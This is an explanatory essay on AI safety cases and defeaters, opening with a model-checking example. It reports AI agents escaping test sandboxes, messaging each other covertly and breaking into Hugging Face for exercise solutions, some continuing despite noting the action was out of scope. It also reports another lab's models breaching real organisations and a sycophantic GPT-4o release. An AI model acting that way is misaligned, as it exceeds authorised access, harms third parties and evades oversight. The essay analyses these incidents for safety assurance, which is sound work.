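|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red | Red |
| 2 | Go | Green | Green |
| 3 | Go | Yellow | Yellow |
| 4 | Go | Impossible, as yellow leads only to red | Green |

The correct program can't take the fourth step, so the counterexample is false. The computer splits "go" into green and yellow and searches again. The new model has three states and no path that avoids red forever, which proves the claim for all 3,000 states of the program.

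In the faulty program, the light can also go from yellow back to green. Its simplified model is the same, so the search finds the same path. But this program can follow the path forever, so the computer reports a real fault.

We can tell the two cases apart only by checking which steps the program can take. Looking at the simplified model isn't enough, and neither is being sure that the light works. Delta rejected counterexamples because they conflicted with Euler's formula, but someone who didn't know what we wanted to prove would get the same result from this check.

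The proof is valid because the simplified model can do everything the program can, and more. If no path in the model breaks the claim, no path in the program does either. For the kinds of claim that the method fully covers, the process also ends, because the program has a finite number of states and each refinement separates some that the model had merged. There are usually several ways to split a state. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the one that keeps the model smallest is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They use a faster method whose models may be larger than necessary.

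They also tried it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, which two other checking programs could not verify. After three refinements, their program found a subtle error in the design.

AI developers have no such guarantee. A test environment leaves out much of what a model could do elsewhere, so a clean result doesn't rule out a failure in use. Developers' safety arguments depend on premises that nobody can prove, and developers need a way to track the doubts about each premise.

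### Safety cases and defeaters

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" is weaker than a universal claim, but some steps of the argument may still be universal, such as "no test computer can reach the internet".

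A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides defeaters into doubts about claims, doubts about evidence and doubts about inferences. Suppose a company wants to test a model on hacking exercises and claims that the tests can't harm anyone else's computers. Its evidence is a scan that found no internet connection on the test computers. The company infers from this that the model can't reach anything outside.

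| Defeater | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting (the claim may be false) | A log shows a test computer contacting an outside website | Stop the tests and withdraw the claim |
| Undermining (the evidence may be unreliable) | Technicians changed the network after the scan | Scan again |
| Undercutting (the conclusion may not follow) | The test computers can send requests to another computer, which is online | Disconnect that computer too, or claim only that the model has no direct connection |

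An undercutting defeater often reveals a hidden lemma. Here, the lemma is that a computer without its own connection can't use another computer's. The claim about direct connections is true, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the tests are harmless. A developer who narrows one step of an argument has to check whether the later steps still follow.

The engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want safety-case writers to search for defeaters systematically rather than wait for an accident to reveal them. Their approach, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also favours deductive steps, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion. The company would then have to state its assumption about other computers as a premise, where a critic could see it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a case gains claims and evidence as people deal with the defeaters.

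*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out the premises for an AI system that learns by debating with a copy of itself. It assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. The developer must then defend four claims:

1. Training has almost reached an equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
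3. The error rate stays below a stated limit while people use the system.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Suppose the limit is one mistake in 10,000 tasks. A system that does a million tasks may then make up to 100 mistakes. If one of them destroys a hospital's records, the fourth claim is false, even though the first three may be true. Measuring the error rate more precisely would not help. The developer would have to prevent the worst mistakes or stop using the system for tasks where one mistake can do so much damage.

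### Agents that got out of a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, and were not supposed to have internet access. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the exercises.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the company's explanation. It is easy to turn into a list of failed premises, though neither document presents it as one.

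| What had to be true for the tests to be safe | What happened | What OpenAI changed or is changing |
|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes kept agents off the internet | Agents found unknown flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes | Separate layers of network isolation, which OpenAI's own models will regularly attack |
| The agents worked separately | They left each other messages in the same service | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
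| Agents would stop if they couldn't solve a task | Some looked for answers on other companies' systems | Rewards for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely |
| The tests were safe without the usual safeguards | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning | Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Staff would act on early warnings | They let the tests continue | Clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run |

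OpenAI had evidence for the first premise because it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the tests missed the flaws that the agents later used. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that establishing a guarantee once is not enough because people keep changing the systems it depends on.

The argument now relies on several barriers. If three barriers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But the failures may not be independent. In July, one software service gave the agents both a way onto the internet and a place to leave messages, so two of the premises in the table failed together.

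The agents' persistence also mattered. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. Unsolved exercises were more than 40 times as likely to come up there as solved ones. This may be partly because agents spent longer on the hard exercises, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Either way, giving agents an acceptable way to stop should help.

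OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. That makes sense for measuring ability, but some of those safeguards also keep a model on task. In later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence because the current system may include improvements that OpenAI made with hindsight, during the investigation, to help its monitors find this kind of behaviour. If so, the system was tested on a case its designers had already seen.

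Better sandboxes would not have fixed the failure to act on warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and getting online. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board, but the people on call advised that stopping wasn't necessary. OpenAI says the leaders who handled an outage on 5 July did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

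Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles Clarke and colleagues' procedure, which treats a counterexample as false only after checking it. In June, the staff let the run continue even though they had confirmed what the agents were doing.

METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published their own 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Readers can use the analysis to check what OpenAI wrote about the attack, but not its account of the warnings in May and June.

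### "The evaluation was misconfigured"

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. The misconfiguration may be a good explanation of how the models reached those organisations, but whether it also helps to defend a safety claim depends on how one uses it.

A developer might claim that its model never attacks outside systems during a test, then add the condition "provided that the test is properly configured" after a breach. If the only sign of a bad configuration is that a model got out, the new claim means that models stay inside whenever they don't get out, which is as empty as Definition P.

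The condition becomes useful if someone can check it before the test begins, without knowing what the model will do. OpenAI's plan to have its own models attack the sandbox is such a check. If they find no way out and another model later does, the developer has to admit that its check was not good enough, and can't just say that the configuration must have been wrong.

Isolating a model also doesn't show what it would do if it could get out. A model that attacks a real company because it can't tell the company from a practice target has some excuse. Some of OpenAI's agents didn't have this excuse, because they wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, and then continued. Others refused to take part. Repairing the sandbox doesn't explain why some continued and others refused, so OpenAI is also changing its training.

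The repaired isolation soon failed too. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network settings. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), teams of the company's strongest models now continually try to get out of its training systems. This gives OpenAI a chance to find the next gap in the isolation before a model in training does, but it doesn't prove that the isolation will hold.

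### Tests that missed the problem

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The following month OpenAI explained that the results of its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

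OpenAI's decision depended on an unstated assumption that its tests would reveal any serious fault. The company responded by adding tests for sycophancy, which is one kind of fault. It also said that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. The second change goes further, because release decisions no longer depend on every important fault showing up in a score.

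The same assumption failed again with a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using the model saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows each task from start to finish. It then restored limited access.

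OpenAI sees this as an argument for releasing models gradually and learning from each stage. That can work if the early failures are mild and somebody notices them. This approach replaces the premise that the tests will catch every serious problem with a weaker one, that any problem they miss will first appear in a form people can contain. The weaker premise can fail too. For example, OpenAI saw early signs in the agents' activity before the Hugging Face attack but let the tests continue.

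### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, eight days after the model got past the repaired isolation, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

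The guidelines address several of the premises that failed in July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- check training data with AI agents and human reviewers, so that training doesn't reward cheating;
- use partly trained versions of the new model to look for gaps in its own sandbox;
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can later alter;
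- measure whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work.

Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning. If the model's reward depended on that reasoning, the model could learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research leader or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the case, and their performance reviews would take it into account. If nobody confirmed a high-priority alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

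A single veto is a strong safeguard if one reviewer sees a problem the others have missed, but a weaker one if they all want the run to go ahead. All the reviewers named here work for the company. The guidelines also cover only training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

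### Writing the argument after the decision

A company that has already decided to train a model can write a safety case to justify the decision. Whenever a critic raises a defeater, the company can add claims and evidence until the critic gives up. Something similar happened with the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

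*nostalgebraist's shortform*, on the Alignment Forum, makes a related criticism of a developer that repeats the same tests on many versions of a model and uses the results to guide further training. A good result then means less, as it does when developers keep reusing a held-out test. A safety case could lose its value in the same way if its authors keep revising it until the reviewers approve.

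Supporters of Assurance 2.0 try to prevent this with counter-cases, which argue that the system is not safe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) says that searching for defeaters in this way reduces confirmation bias. How much it helps probably depends on who searches. A team that wants to start training next week may write a weak counter-case, so it would be better to have it written by people who gain nothing from a quick approval.

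What a company adds to the case after a failure also matters. OpenAI revised its argument about isolation after the Hugging Face attack, but the revised argument still ruled out a model in training getting online. When one did, OpenAI stopped training. If it had claimed only that models stay isolated in properly configured sandboxes, it could have blamed the configuration and continued training.

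A company could also agree in advance on what evidence it needs. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI systems may become before their developers have shown that the safeguards are sufficient. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, to help set common benchmarks.

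If several companies shared a limit, none of them could quietly lower it for its own next model. But OpenAI says that the limits could change as safeguards improve, so someone has to decide when the safeguards are good enough. The companies can't use perplexity to decide this, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how well anyone can monitor the model. They would have to agree on a test of the monitoring, preferably before they know which of their models would pass.
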